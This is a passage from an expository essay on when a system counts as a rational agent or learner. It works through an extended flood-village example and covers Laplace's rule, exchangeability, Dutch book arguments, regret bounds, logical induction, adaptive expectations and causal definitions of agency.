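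Their main theorem concerns deterministic policies, which always lead to the same action after the same history. A policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal in some environment with a goal, meaning that every other policy does worse there.

Suppose a third village never moves its grain and loses it every year. Its environment contains a river god who wants the grain to stay where it is. Each year that the village leaves the grain there, the god grants a blessing with probability 3/4, but once the village moves it, no further blessing is possible. The goal is to receive at least one blessing, and the villagers cannot tell whether they have received one.

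If the village moves its grain in the first year, its probability of success is zero. If it first moves in the third year, it has had two chances, and the probability is 1 − (1/4)², or about 94%. If it never moves, the probability approaches 100% over the years. A village that moved only after a very snowy winter would also do worse, if such winters sometimes happen. So never moving is the only optimal policy, and the village that loses all its grain behaves as an ideally rational believer in this god would.

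The same construction works for a village that moves its grain in even-numbered years or always moves it a week too late. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses such an environment in its proof. Inputs arrive at random, each step succeeds with probability 3/4, and the first departure from the policy makes all later success impossible.

The other half of the theorem concerns villages that toss a coin each spring. Such a village's chance of success is an average over the fixed plans that the coin might produce. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so at least one fixed plan does at least as well as the coin, and tossing the coin is never the only optimal policy. But even random behaviour is optimal for a trivial goal, such as one that can't be achieved, because every policy does equally well at it.

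Random behavior can also be rational. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of the absent-minded driver, a well-known problem in decision theory. In a simple form, a driver needs the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one in four chance of taking the right one, which is the best he can do without memory.

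So we cannot tell rational systems from others by checking whether their behavior fits some goal. McGregor and colleagues call this result a kind of "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. It also undermines a quick argument that learning makes a system rational. The flood village behaves as if it wanted dry grain, but it already behaved as if it wanted something before it learned anything.

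### Ruling out the river god

The river god's demand is a poor explanation of the village's behaviour because "this village never moves its grain" is shorter and predicts exactly as much. A preference for simple goals would not exclude the demand, since "leave the grain where it is" is at least as short as "keep the grain dry". For a village with forty pages of customs, the god would have to demand all forty pages. Keeping the grain dry, by contrast, is a short goal from which many separate customs follow once one adds some facts about the river. Simplicity helps when one compares a goal with a mechanical description of the same behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do, but not when one only ranks goals against each other.

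A better reason to reject the god is that he does not help an observer predict what the village will do. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do after any possible sequence of inputs, which leaves nothing to predict. But an anthropologist who has watched the village for ten years has not seen how it would act in every situation. To work out what the god would demand in a new one, she would already have to know what the village would do. If she instead assumes that the village's goal is dry grain, she can predict behavior that she has not yet seen.

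This is probably the best answer to the theorem. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't explain why some attributions are more productive than others, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation will be part of the explanation. But the answer makes as-if rationality depend on the observer. Someone who knew every detail of the village and could compute without limit would gain nothing by attributing beliefs to it. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that whether the village has beliefs depends only on the village.

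One could also restrict the admissible goals in advance, as Orseau and colleagues did with their four balloons. If only dry grain, full stomachs and living children count, the village that never moves is far from optimal. But somebody then has to defend the list, and allowing only survival and reproduction would again make plants rational. Judging the village against the real river instead of an imagined one would not be enough either, because, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out, a goal that assigns zero reward to everything is consistent with any behaviour.

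### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neurobiology that is part of wider work on the free energy principle, describes a living thing as if it inferred the causes of its inputs. An organism stays alive only within a narrow range of conditions, so one can describe it as having a model in which those conditions are probable. When an input is improbable according to the model, the system can revise its beliefs about what caused the input or act to bring about more probable inputs. Both responses can reduce free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the improbability of the inputs, measured on a logarithmic scale. The theory also represents preferences as probabilities, so a village that prefers dry grain is described as expecting its grain to be dry and carting it uphill to make that come true.

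Biehl and Virgo explain that the original version of this theory derives the system's model from its actual environment, so the model cannot include the river god. But this also means the model can hardly be wrong, and a village that moves its grain because it fears a spirit would seem to get a model of the river with no spirit in it. McGregor and colleagues add that supporters of the principle apply it to very general physical systems, including non-living ones, so having such a model would not distinguish the village from many other things.

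An older debate concerns whether self-maintenance amounts to having a goal. Gaines thinks that goal-based models suit any system that actively creates the conditions for its own persistence. If the system returns to its earlier state after each disturbance, an observer will naturally see it as seeking that state. Yet he also writes that "a reactive persistent system in itself has no goals or intentions." We picked the system out because it persists, so its persistence is weak evidence that it was aiming at anything.

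Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, nevertheless propose to use the theory to assess agency, chiefly in AI systems. They want an agent's actions to follow from its beliefs and desires, to be coherent given its model of the world, and to be traceable to its internal states. As a measure they use empowerment, which is the mutual information between the system's action and its next observation:

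empowerment = max I(A; O)

A is the action, O is the observation, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. In effect it measures how many different outcomes the system can reliably bring about.

Their example is a simulated maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. A sign shows where the cheese is. The agent can go left, go right or visit the sign, but it can't leave an arm once it has entered. At the start, its empowerment is 1 bit. Left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option and visiting the sign counts as the other. Once the agent enters an arm, every action leads to the same observation, so its empowerment drops to zero. After it visits the sign, all three actions have different, predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues interpret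 these values as intermediate, low and high agency.

By the same measure, learning about floods can increase a household's agency. Suppose it can store its grain on low ground or on the ridge, and cares only whether the grain ends up wet or dry. If the household thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood, its empowerment is 0.32 bits, because grain stored on low ground could end up either wet or dry. Once it learns that the flood always comes, its empowerment rises to 1 bit. But if it becomes certain that this year will be dry, its empowerment falls to zero, because the grain will stay dry in either place. It would be strange to conclude that the household stops being an agent in a dry year. Empowerment seems to measure how much control a situation offers rather than whether something acts.

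Wilson and colleagues acknowledge some of these difficulties. If they take the system's preferences into account, an agent that always goes to the sign first has zero empowerment at the start, because it would never choose anything else. The result also depends on how the observations are described. In a standard software version of the maze with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves, so they had to design a simpler maze to show the increase.

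### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can assess agency without making choices of this kind. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a further choice that the system itself does not settle. Together these choices form a reference frame, and whether a system is an agent depends on which frame is used.

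One would have to decide whether the village's boundary includes the sheds on the ridge or the carpenter who lives downstream. Whether the village or the river is the source of the yearly move depends on which causes one includes in the model. Similarly, under the causal definition in *Discovering Agents*, a thermostat is not an agent by itself but is one together with the process that created it. Goals are just as flexible. Abel and colleagues observe that one could credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°C, with the goal of setting the room to 20°C, and a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

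Abel and colleagues are right that these choices are necessary, but calling them arbitrary seems too strong. Whether a hill counts as a mountain depends on a cut-off, but some cut-offs are more useful than others, and once we have chosen one, the hill's height determines the answer. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame, and they acknowledge that they have neither formally defined a frame nor proved their claim. Physicists can convert a measurement made in one frame into another, but no comparable conversion yet exists for agency. The boundary is also a doubtful example, because someone who redraws it may be asking about a different system.

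The point about adaptation is stronger for the flood village. Suppose the village has followed one rule since it was founded, which is to cart the grain when the water turns brown. It adapts every spring if any response to a change in the river counts as adaptation. If only a change in the rule counts, it has never adapted, while a neighbouring village that moved its fixed date after three early floods has adapted once.

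## When a rule for learning is itself rational

A village that moves its carting date after three early floods has changed its policy, but three may not have been the right number. One early flood may be an accident, and a village that waits for ten will lose a lot of grain. Any system that learns has a rule, usually unwritten, for how much past events change what it does next. We can ask whether that rule is good without first settling what the system believes or wants.

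The central question of Simon Huttegger's book *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) is when a rule for learning is itself rational. The book's introduction, *Abstract Models of Learning* (2017), counts plants, bacteria and search engines among the things that can learn. But it points out that irrelevant or harmful influences can alter a system's state as easily as good evidence can, so some changes must be better responses than others. One can judge these changes by whether they are consistent or by how well the learner does.

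### Laplace's rule

In the 1770s the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to predict an event from how often it has happened so far. Applied to floods, his rule is

probability of a flood next year = (floods + 1) ÷ (years + 2)

After ten floods in ten years, this gives 11/12, or about 92%. After nine floods in ten years it gives 10/12, and with no record at all it gives 1/2.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, sets out the derivation. Suppose the river has a fixed but unknown chance p of flooding in any year, the years are independent, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After r floods in m years, the values of p that fit the record best have become more probable. Averaging p over these revised probabilities gives

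∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp = (r + 1) ÷ (m + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The rule doesn't depend on the "unknown chance", which is a slightly mysterious quantity. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered an urn with a finite number of balls. The village equivalent is a box with one ticket for each year, marked "flood" or "dry", where every possible number of flood tickets is equally likely. If the first ten tickets drawn are all marked "flood", the probability that the next one is too is again 11/12, whether the box held 20 tickets or 2,000.

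Zabell explains this coincidence by exchangeability. A person's probabilities are exchangeable if the probability of a record depends only on how many floods it contains and not on their order. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the record flood–flood–dry has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and flood–dry–flood has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. A person who judges the order of the years irrelevant can therefore treat them like tickets drawn from a box without believing in a box or a hidden chance.

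The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that someone who regards an endless series of years as exchangeable must, after a long enough record, expect floods at about the frequency observed so far. The exception is someone who ruled that frequency out at the start. Zabell calls this a coherence explanation of induction, because it would be inconsistent to treat past and future years as interchangeable and then ignore the past ones. It does not answer Hume's question of why we should treat them as interchangeable.

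To get Laplace's figure of 11/12, one has to assume both exchangeability and that every total number of floods is equally likely. If the villagers knew that exactly five of ten tickets said "flood", the order would still be irrelevant, but each flood would make the next one less likely, and after five floods the probability of another would be zero. A learner can therefore be coherent and still consider an event less likely after seeing it happen.

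The equal-likelihood assumption also has an odd consequence for general claims. After ten floods in ten years, Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 11/111, or about 10%, to a flood in every one of the next hundred years. The probability of a flood every year for ever is zero, however long the record. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan accepted this and denied that any finite experience could support such a claim. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch suggested in 1919 that one could instead give the general claim some starting probability of its own. If the villagers start with 10% for "it floods every year" and otherwise follow Laplace, ten floods raise that 10% to 55%. Zabell finds this reasonable, because a starting probability of zero amounts to certainty that the claim is false rather than neutrality about it.

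### Floods every second year

Suppose that the river floods in the first year, stays low in the second, floods in the third, and goes on alternating for ever. Laplace's rule then gives these probabilities:

| Year | What the river does | Probability of a flood by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floods | 50% |
| 2 | Stays low | 66.7% |
| 3 | Floods | 50% |
| 4 | Stays low | 60% |
| 20 | Stays low | 52.4% |
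| 21 | Floods | 50% |

The probability stays close to 1/2 forever, although a child would probably have noticed the pattern within a few years. Its small deviations from 1/2 are also in the wrong direction, since it is highest just before the dry years. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who judges the order of the years irrelevant cannot learn a pattern in that order.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic, which contains rules much like Laplace's. He complained that someone using such rules could learn that nine tenths of the balls in an urn are red, but not that every other ball is. *Pattern Learning* (2017), a chapter of Huttegger's book, replies that de Finetti had already supplied a remedy, called partial exchangeability. In one simple version, the villagers keep separate records for years that follow a flood and years that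 follow a dry year, and apply Laplace's rule to each. If flood and dry years alternate for twenty years, ending with a dry one, then each of the nine earlier dry years was followed by a flood, and the probability of a flood in year 21 is 10/11.

A river that flooded every third year would still baffle this village, because a dry year would sometimes come before a flood and sometimes another dry year. The village would need to keep records by the last two years instead of the last one. According to the chapter, one can modify learning procedures so that they can in principle recognise any finite pattern, but somebody has to choose which kinds of order to attend to.

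Wolfgang Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, doubts that reasonable probabilities should have any such symmetry. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails for twenty tosses, he thinks heads is the better bet for the next toss. The same results in a jumbled order would not favor heads, yet exchangeability requires treating the two records alike. Schwarz would rather divide his initial confidence between a stable chance process and several simple patterns. This works well for the river. If the villagers give 1% to "floods alternate, starting with a flood" and 99% to Laplace's assumptions, ten alternating years raise the 1% to about 97%. Schwarz tentatively suggests that de Finetti's theorem could still describe the part of such an opinion that assumes no pattern.

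### Planning to change one's mind

All these villages respond to evidence in the same way and differ only in the probabilities they start with. When they learn that E is true, and nothing more, their new probability for any claim A is their old probability for A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A and E) ÷ P_old(E)

Conditionalisation is the standard Bayesian rule for changing beliefs. The best-known argument for it is a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who breaks the rule would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes David Lewis's version.

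Suppose the villagers think there is a 50% chance of heavy snow in the mountains and, if it comes, an 80% chance of an early flood. But by custom they never let a snowy winter raise their confidence in an early flood above 60%. Before winter, a bookmaker sells them three bets:

| Bet | Price | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 sacks | 10 sacks if there is heavy snow and then an early flood |
| 2 | 4 sacks | 8 sacks if there is no heavy snow |
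| 3 | 1 sack | 2 sacks if there is heavy snow |

By the villagers' own probabilities, each price is fair. They pay nine sacks in all. If no heavy snow comes, they get eight back and lose one. If it comes, they get two back, and the bookmaker offers them six more in return for a promise to pay him ten if the flood is early. They now think an early flood is 60% likely, so this also looks fair to them. The promise cancels out their first bet, so they have again received eight sacks for nine. If custom instead raised their confidence too far, the bookmaker would reverse the bets.

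Bas van Fraassen objected that the bookmaker has to know in advance how the villagers will break the rule. If they only react to the snow when it comes, the bookmaker cannot tell which side of the bets to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument counts, at most, against having a plan that deviates from conditionalisation. This makes the argument considerably weaker when applied to a person who makes up her mind as she goes along, but it may matter less for a village, because a custom is a plan that outsiders can know in advance.

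The bookmaker also needs to know what the villagers will find out. If heavy snow fell and nobody told them, they would not change their minds, so he could not buy back the first bet cheaply and they might finish three sacks ahead. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) that the theorems behind such arguments depend on substantial assumptions about which evidence a person might acquire, and that the arguments for conditionalisation are invalid.

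A similar argument supports a principle called Reflection, which looks plainly wrong in some cases. Under Reflection, if you learned that you would later give a claim a probability of 10%, you should give it 10% now. William Talbott's counterexample concerns a woman who had spaghetti last night. She eats it about one day in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten the dinner and will give a probability of 10% to the claim that she had spaghetti that night. She clearly shouldn't give that claim 10% today. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* asks whether philosophers should therefore reject all arguments that use bets made at different times, and criticizes one proposed test for separating the good ones from the bad.

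Even if conditionalisation is right, it does not guarantee that anyone learns. There are 1,024 possible ten-year records of flood and dry years. A villager who gives each record the same probability will, after nine floods in nine years, still give a flood in the tenth year a probability of 1/2. She has conditionalised correctly but learned nothing about what the river will do next. *Consistency and Symmetry* (2017), another chapter of Huttegger's book, therefore requires both consistent beliefs that change consistently and some symmetry, such as exchangeability, that connects past cases with future ones.

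### A jar of beans

Most things that learn do not assign probabilities to 1,024 records. Huttegger's more unusual claim is that one can justify much simpler rules in the same way as the Bayesian ones, even when the simpler rules don't maximise expected utility.

His main example is the basic model of reinforcement learning, in which options that have brought rewards become more likely to be chosen. A household could carry it out with a jar of beans. The jar starts with one white bean for storing grain on the ridge and one black bean for storing it on low ground. Each year someone draws a bean at random, puts it back, and stores the grain accordingly. For every sack that survives, the household adds another bean of the same colour. If the first draw is white and four sacks survive, the jar then holds five white beans and one black, so the chance of choosing the ridge next year is 5/6. The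 household can do all this without keeping a record of the river or having an opinion about it.

Huttegger's chapter on bounded rationality derives this model from two kinds of principle. One is a choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in the late 1950s, which implies that adding options doesn't change the ratio between the chances of choosing any two existing ones. If the household adds two red beans for the church loft, the ridge is still five times as likely as low ground. The other is that experiences commute, meaning that their order doesn't change their joint effect. Saving four sacks on the ridge one year and three the next leaves the same beans in the jar as saving three and then four.

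Huttegger concludes that sophisticated and simple learners differ less in their principles than in the information they use. That seems right as a comparison of the rules, and it extends the coherence standard to systems that have no beliefs to compare. But the derivation only establishes which principles one would have to accept for the jar to be a sensible method, not that the household accepts them or that they suit the river. Because the jar doesn't track order, it has the same trouble with alternating floods as Laplace's rule.

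### Doing nearly as well as the best option

Another way to assess a learning rule is to prove how badly it can do. Computer scientists often measure this by regret, which is how much worse a learner has done over a period than the best fixed alternative in a given set:

regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best fixed option

Suppose a household owns two almanacs that give different dates for carting grain. Following either one costs some fraction of the harvest each year, between 0 and 1, and the household has no idea which is better. The exponential-weights algorithm tells it to give each almanac a weight of 1 and to divide the grain between the two dates in proportion to the weights. After each year, it multiplies each almanac's weight by

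e^(−η × loss)

where η is a number that determines how strongly the household reacts. For 100 years and two options, a good value is 0.235. An almanac that would have cost the whole harvest then keeps 79% of its weight.

If one almanac is always disastrous and the other always right, the household carts half its grain by the bad almanac's date in the first year. After five years it carts 24% by that date, and after ten years 9%. Over the century it loses about 3.2 harvests. It would have lost none by following the good almanac alone, so its regret is 3.2 harvests.

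Less convenient almanacs can produce more regret, but there is an upper limit. The total weight of the almanacs shrinks every year the household does badly, by a factor of at most e^(−η × household's loss + η²/8). But the total can never be smaller than the weight of the best almanac. Comparing the two after T years with N options gives

regret ≤ (ln N) ÷ η + ηT ÷ 8

The first term is the loss from not knowing at the start which option is best, and the second is the loss from overreacting to single years. With two options, 100 years and η = 0.235, each term is about 2.94, so the regret is at most about 5.9. With η adjusted for 10,000 years, the bound would be 59, or about 0.6% of a harvest per year.

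The bound requires no assumption about the river. It would hold even if an enemy of the village chose all the errors in the almanacs. A household that can't divide its grain has to draw lots in proportion to the weights, and the bound then applies to its average loss.

A system can have such a guarantee even if none of its parts has learned anything. The two farming families, for example, never change how they sow. If they start with equal amounts of grain, the better family will always have half of what the village would have had if that family had owned all the grain from the beginning. The two families together therefore can't have less than that half, whatever the river does. The guarantee comes entirely from the better family's growing share of the grain.

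### Strategies that a learner can test

Bayesian consistency means obeying the laws of probability, which require full confidence in every logical truth, including those that nobody has had time to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that less than full confidence may be more reasonable for someone who has no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that estimates made with limited computing resources cannot be expected to obey these laws, because obeying them itself takes computation.

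Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical claims, where the price of each claim, between 0 and 1, is the learner's probability for it. Traders buy and sell using strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it. The learner may therefore make mistakes and lose some money to a trader, but it can't keep losing money to that trader forever. For example, if no efficient strategy can predict the remote decimal digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" has to approach 10%. *ARCHES* notes two gaps in the theory, which puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve and gives no useful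 estimate of how much computation a task will take.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its learner faces a series of decisions. For each, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The paper calls the learner rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the learner estimates, the learner must keep testing it. The learner may go on rejecting that hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

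Suppose a village expects to save 70% of its grain each year, and a newcomer claims that his cellar would save 90%. The villagers don't have to believe him, but they can't dismiss him forever without trying the cellar. If they try it repeatedly and it saves only half the grain, they may usually ignore his promises, but they must still try it now and then as long as he keeps making them.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such a learner with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to what the account holds. The learner does what the highest bidder recommends, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward that follows. Hypotheses that promise too much soon run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which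 keeps the learner's average overestimation small, but each hypothesis's allowances still add up without limit over time.

If the learner can efficiently identify an option that is sure to give at least a certain reward, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. It also learns to value unpredictable options correctly. Suppose it must choose between a fixed reward and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π. If it cannot predict the digits better than chance, it should learn to choose the digit when the fixed reward is below 1/2 and the fixed reward when it is above 1/2.

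This standard can conflict with regret. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example, restated here with a trader who predicts perfectly what the village will do. He offers the village a choice between half a sack of grain and a closed box. The box contains a whole sack if he predicted that the village would take the half sack, and nothing otherwise. A village that takes the half sack every time gets 50 sacks in 100 rounds. Its regret is also 50, because the boxes it left behind held 100 sacks. If it alternates between the two options, its regret falls to 25 even though it gets only 25 sacks, because either fixed option would have given it 50 on the same series of offers.

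A learner that meets the conditions of Oesterheld and colleagues takes the half sack almost every time. They consider only rewards the learner actually receives, and they find it implausible that rationality should require anyone to randomise to reduce regret. In this example they seem to be right. If the village had been going to open the box, it would have been empty, so it makes little sense to regret leaving it closed. But an ordinary river doesn't predict what the village will do, so in that case the almanac the household ignored is a fair comparison.

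### A forecast that is always ten centimetres short

Low regret or coherent beliefs can coexist with an error that never goes away. Suppose each flood is 2 cm higher than the last, perhaps because silt is raising the riverbed. The village carpenter forecasts the next flood by correcting 20% of his latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (actual height − old forecast)

If he was exactly right this year, he will be 2 cm too low next year, 3.6 cm the year after and 8.9 cm after ten years. The error approaches 10 cm, because correcting 20% of a 10 cm error raises his estimate by 2 cm, which is how much the river rises each year.

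Economists call such forecasts adaptive expectations, and in the 1950s and 1960s they often assumed that people predicted prices and inflation this way. If inflation rises steadily, such people underestimate it by the same amount every year. Critics thought it absurd that anyone would make the same expensive mistake for decades. The carpenter could notice that every error has been 10 cm in the same direction and add 10 cm. In 1961, John Muth proposed that economists instead assume rational expectations, which means, roughly, that people's forecasts contain no error they could have predicted from the information they had.

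The reply is that this leaves out how people learn. According to QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, rational expectations models assume that people know far more than the economist who studies them. The economist Thomas Sargent and others therefore explored models in which people estimate what they need to know from data, as an economist would. In one such model, the price of a good depends partly on the price people expect, and people form their expectation by averaging past prices together with an initial guess. Their expectation approaches the rational one, but in QuantEcon's simulation, with an initial guess that counts as much as fifty observations, 52% of the original error remains after 400 periods.

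Sargent also worried about the "sensitivity of outcomes to details of adaptive algorithms." Once economists give up rational expectations, they have to decide what people know, how fast they learn and what they start out believing, and another economist could decide differently. Many were wary of this freedom. QuantEcon cites Robert Lucas's warning to beware of theorists bearing free parameters.

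How well the carpenter's rule works depends on the river. On the rising river, the average of all past floods would be a far worse forecast, falling 41 cm below the next flood after 40 years. If the river's typical height stays constant and single floods vary around it with a standard deviation of 30 cm, the average slowly settles on the right height, while the carpenter's forecast keeps varying by about 10 cm in either direction. If the typical height drifts at random, correcting a fixed share of each error is the best method, as Muth himself had shown in 1960, provided the share is right for the river.

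### Options that nobody has thought of

The carpenter would stop being 10 cm short if he considered the hypothesis that floods are rising. Every guarantee discussed here similarly depends on which hypotheses or options the learner considers. A Bayesian never comes to believe a hypothesis she initially gave zero probability. Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best option in a set, but every option in the set may be poor.

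Suppose a household on the alternating river has two options, to prepare for a flood every year or to prepare for a dry year every year, and loses one harvest whenever it prepares wrongly. Over 100 years, each option loses 50 harvests. A household that loses 55 has very low regret, although anyone who spotted the pattern would have lost nothing. If the household adds a third option, "prepare for a flood every other year, starting with the first", the bound on its regret rises only from 5.9 to 7.4 harvests. Because the new option is always right, the household can now lose at most 7.4 harvests in total.

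Adding hypotheses raises the bound surprisingly little. With 1,000 of them, it is still only 18.6 harvests. It takes more work to compute what each one recommends, and someone has to think of them first. Oesterheld and colleagues allow any set of hypotheses, such as all computer programs below a certain size. But they also prove that if the set contains everything computable within a given time limit, then, apart from trivial cases, no learner that meets their criterion can be computed within that limit.

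Whether a learner counts as rational in this sense therefore depends heavily on the alternatives it is compared with. A village that has considered only two places to store grain may have a faultless learning rule and still do worse than a village that thought of building a boat.

### Choices that change later floods

Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed option on the losses the learner actually faced. That is reasonable if the river would have done the same whatever the village did. But suppose the willows on the bank slow the water, and each year the village can cut them for fuel or leave them. The village loses 0.3 of a harvest if it leaves them, mainly because it has to buy fuel elsewhere, and 0.2 if it cuts them. If it cut them the year before, however, the flood does additional damage worth 0.5 of a harvest, whatever the village does this year.

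A village that cuts the willows every year for a century loses 0.2 of a harvest in the first year and 0.7 in each later year, or 69.5 harvests in total. With the same floods, it would have lost 0.1 more each year by leaving the willows, or 79.5 in total. By this comparison, cutting was the better option and the village has no regret. But if it had left the willows alone from the start, the additional damage would never have occurred and it would have lost only 30 harvests.

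Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced the term "policy regret" in 2012 for the second comparison, which accounts for how the environment would have responded to the alternative. The village's policy regret is 39.5 harvests. An exponential-weights learner would have done little better, because cutting looks better by 0.1 every year, so the algorithm gives it more and more weight. Levees create a similar problem by encouraging people to settle on low ground. The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues does not help here either, because they designed it to maximize the reward for the present decision, regardless of its effect on later ones.

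Policy regret could replace regret as the standard, but no rule can guarantee that it will be low in every environment. Suppose that cutting the willows in the first year would permanently ruin one valley, while leaving them would permanently ruin another, where they carry a blight. A village that doesn't know which valley it is in must still choose whether to cut them that year, and anything it learns afterwards comes too late. Arora and colleagues showed that low policy regret is achievable when the effects of past choices last only for a limited time, as they do with the willows that grow back.

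### Fit to the actual river

Supporters of ecological rationality, among them the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, would say it was a mistake to ask for guarantees for every conceivable river. Riedl (2022), in *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, contrasts their view with the axiomatic approach, a form of the coherence standard. Ecological rationalists judge a way of deciding by how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it. They think that real environments involve uncertainty that people can't sensibly express as known risks, and that simple rules of thumb often work better there than elaborate calculation.

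This can be true even when the simple rule ignores a real regularity. Suppose again that floods rise by 2 cm a year, but individual floods vary by 30 cm around this trend. After five years, the carpenter could take the average of the five floods, or fit a straight line through them and extend it by a year. The average ignores the trend, so across many such cases its forecasts would be 6 cm too low. Yet it typically misses the next year's expected height by about 15 cm, while the line misses it by about 31 cm, because five scattered points give a poor estimate of the slope. With twenty years of records, the line does better, missing by 14 cm compared with 22 cm for the average.

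The ecological view therefore gives a good reason not to call the carpenter irrational for ignoring the trend in the fifth year. Riedl thinks this view need not conflict with the axiomatic approach. If one counts the time and effort that thinking takes, many rules of thumb that look like errors turn out to be the best use of limited resources.

Judging a learner's rationality by fit to the environment, though, is a version of the success standard, so a rule that fits the river by luck counts as much as one that someone chose well. The fit is also hard for anyone in the village to recognise. In the example, the straight line becomes the better method once there are fourteen years of records. To know to switch then, the carpenter would have to know how fast the floods are rising and how much they vary, which is most of what he was trying to find out.

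## Adapting to what one's actions do

Villagers can know to the day when their river will rise without having learned what carting their grain to a ridge achieves. If they have always done this and the grain has always stayed dry, they may do it because the ridge keeps grain dry, or just out of habit when the water is due. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses this kind of difference to define agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

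The idea comes from Dennett's view that an agent acts as it does because it expects a result that it wants. A firm sets its price to make a profit. If it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price. To apply the definition, we therefore need to know what a system would do if its actions had different effects, and we may not be able to learn this from a record of what it has done.

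### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise with structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and chance. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

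P(cheese | goes right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Going left works only 30% of the time. Other values of p and q give these results:

| Mouse ends up on the side it chose | Cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 58% | 42% |

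If the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that finds this out should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose, because it will then probably slide right. In the last row, the ice is slipperier than at first, but going right is still better. An experimenter who made only that change would see no adaptation even in a perfectly rational mouse.

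The model also contains a mechanism node for each variable, representing how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is p, the mechanism for the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. A mechanism intervention is a lasting change to a mechanism, which gives the system a chance to adapt. Moving the cheese to the left in every trial from now on is a mechanism intervention, but picking up the mouse once and putting it down on the right is not, because the mouse can't learn from a single event in time to respond to it.

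If changing q while holding everything else fixed changes the policy, the model has an arrow from the mechanism of the cheese to the policy. Scientists often assume there are no such arrows. For instance, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in Peru as in Norway. This assumption fails for an agent, because its policy depends on how other things respond to what it does.

This also helps to separate aims from side effects. Carting grain uphill wears ruts in the road. If the villagers would cart the same way on a road that never wore down, they are not trying to make ruts. If they would stop carting grain to the ridge once it no longer kept the grain dry, then keeping grain dry is at least part of their aim.

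### A rock, a thermostat and a policy that no longer learns

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They think the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistakenly count it as one, because that method is based only on what a system actually does.

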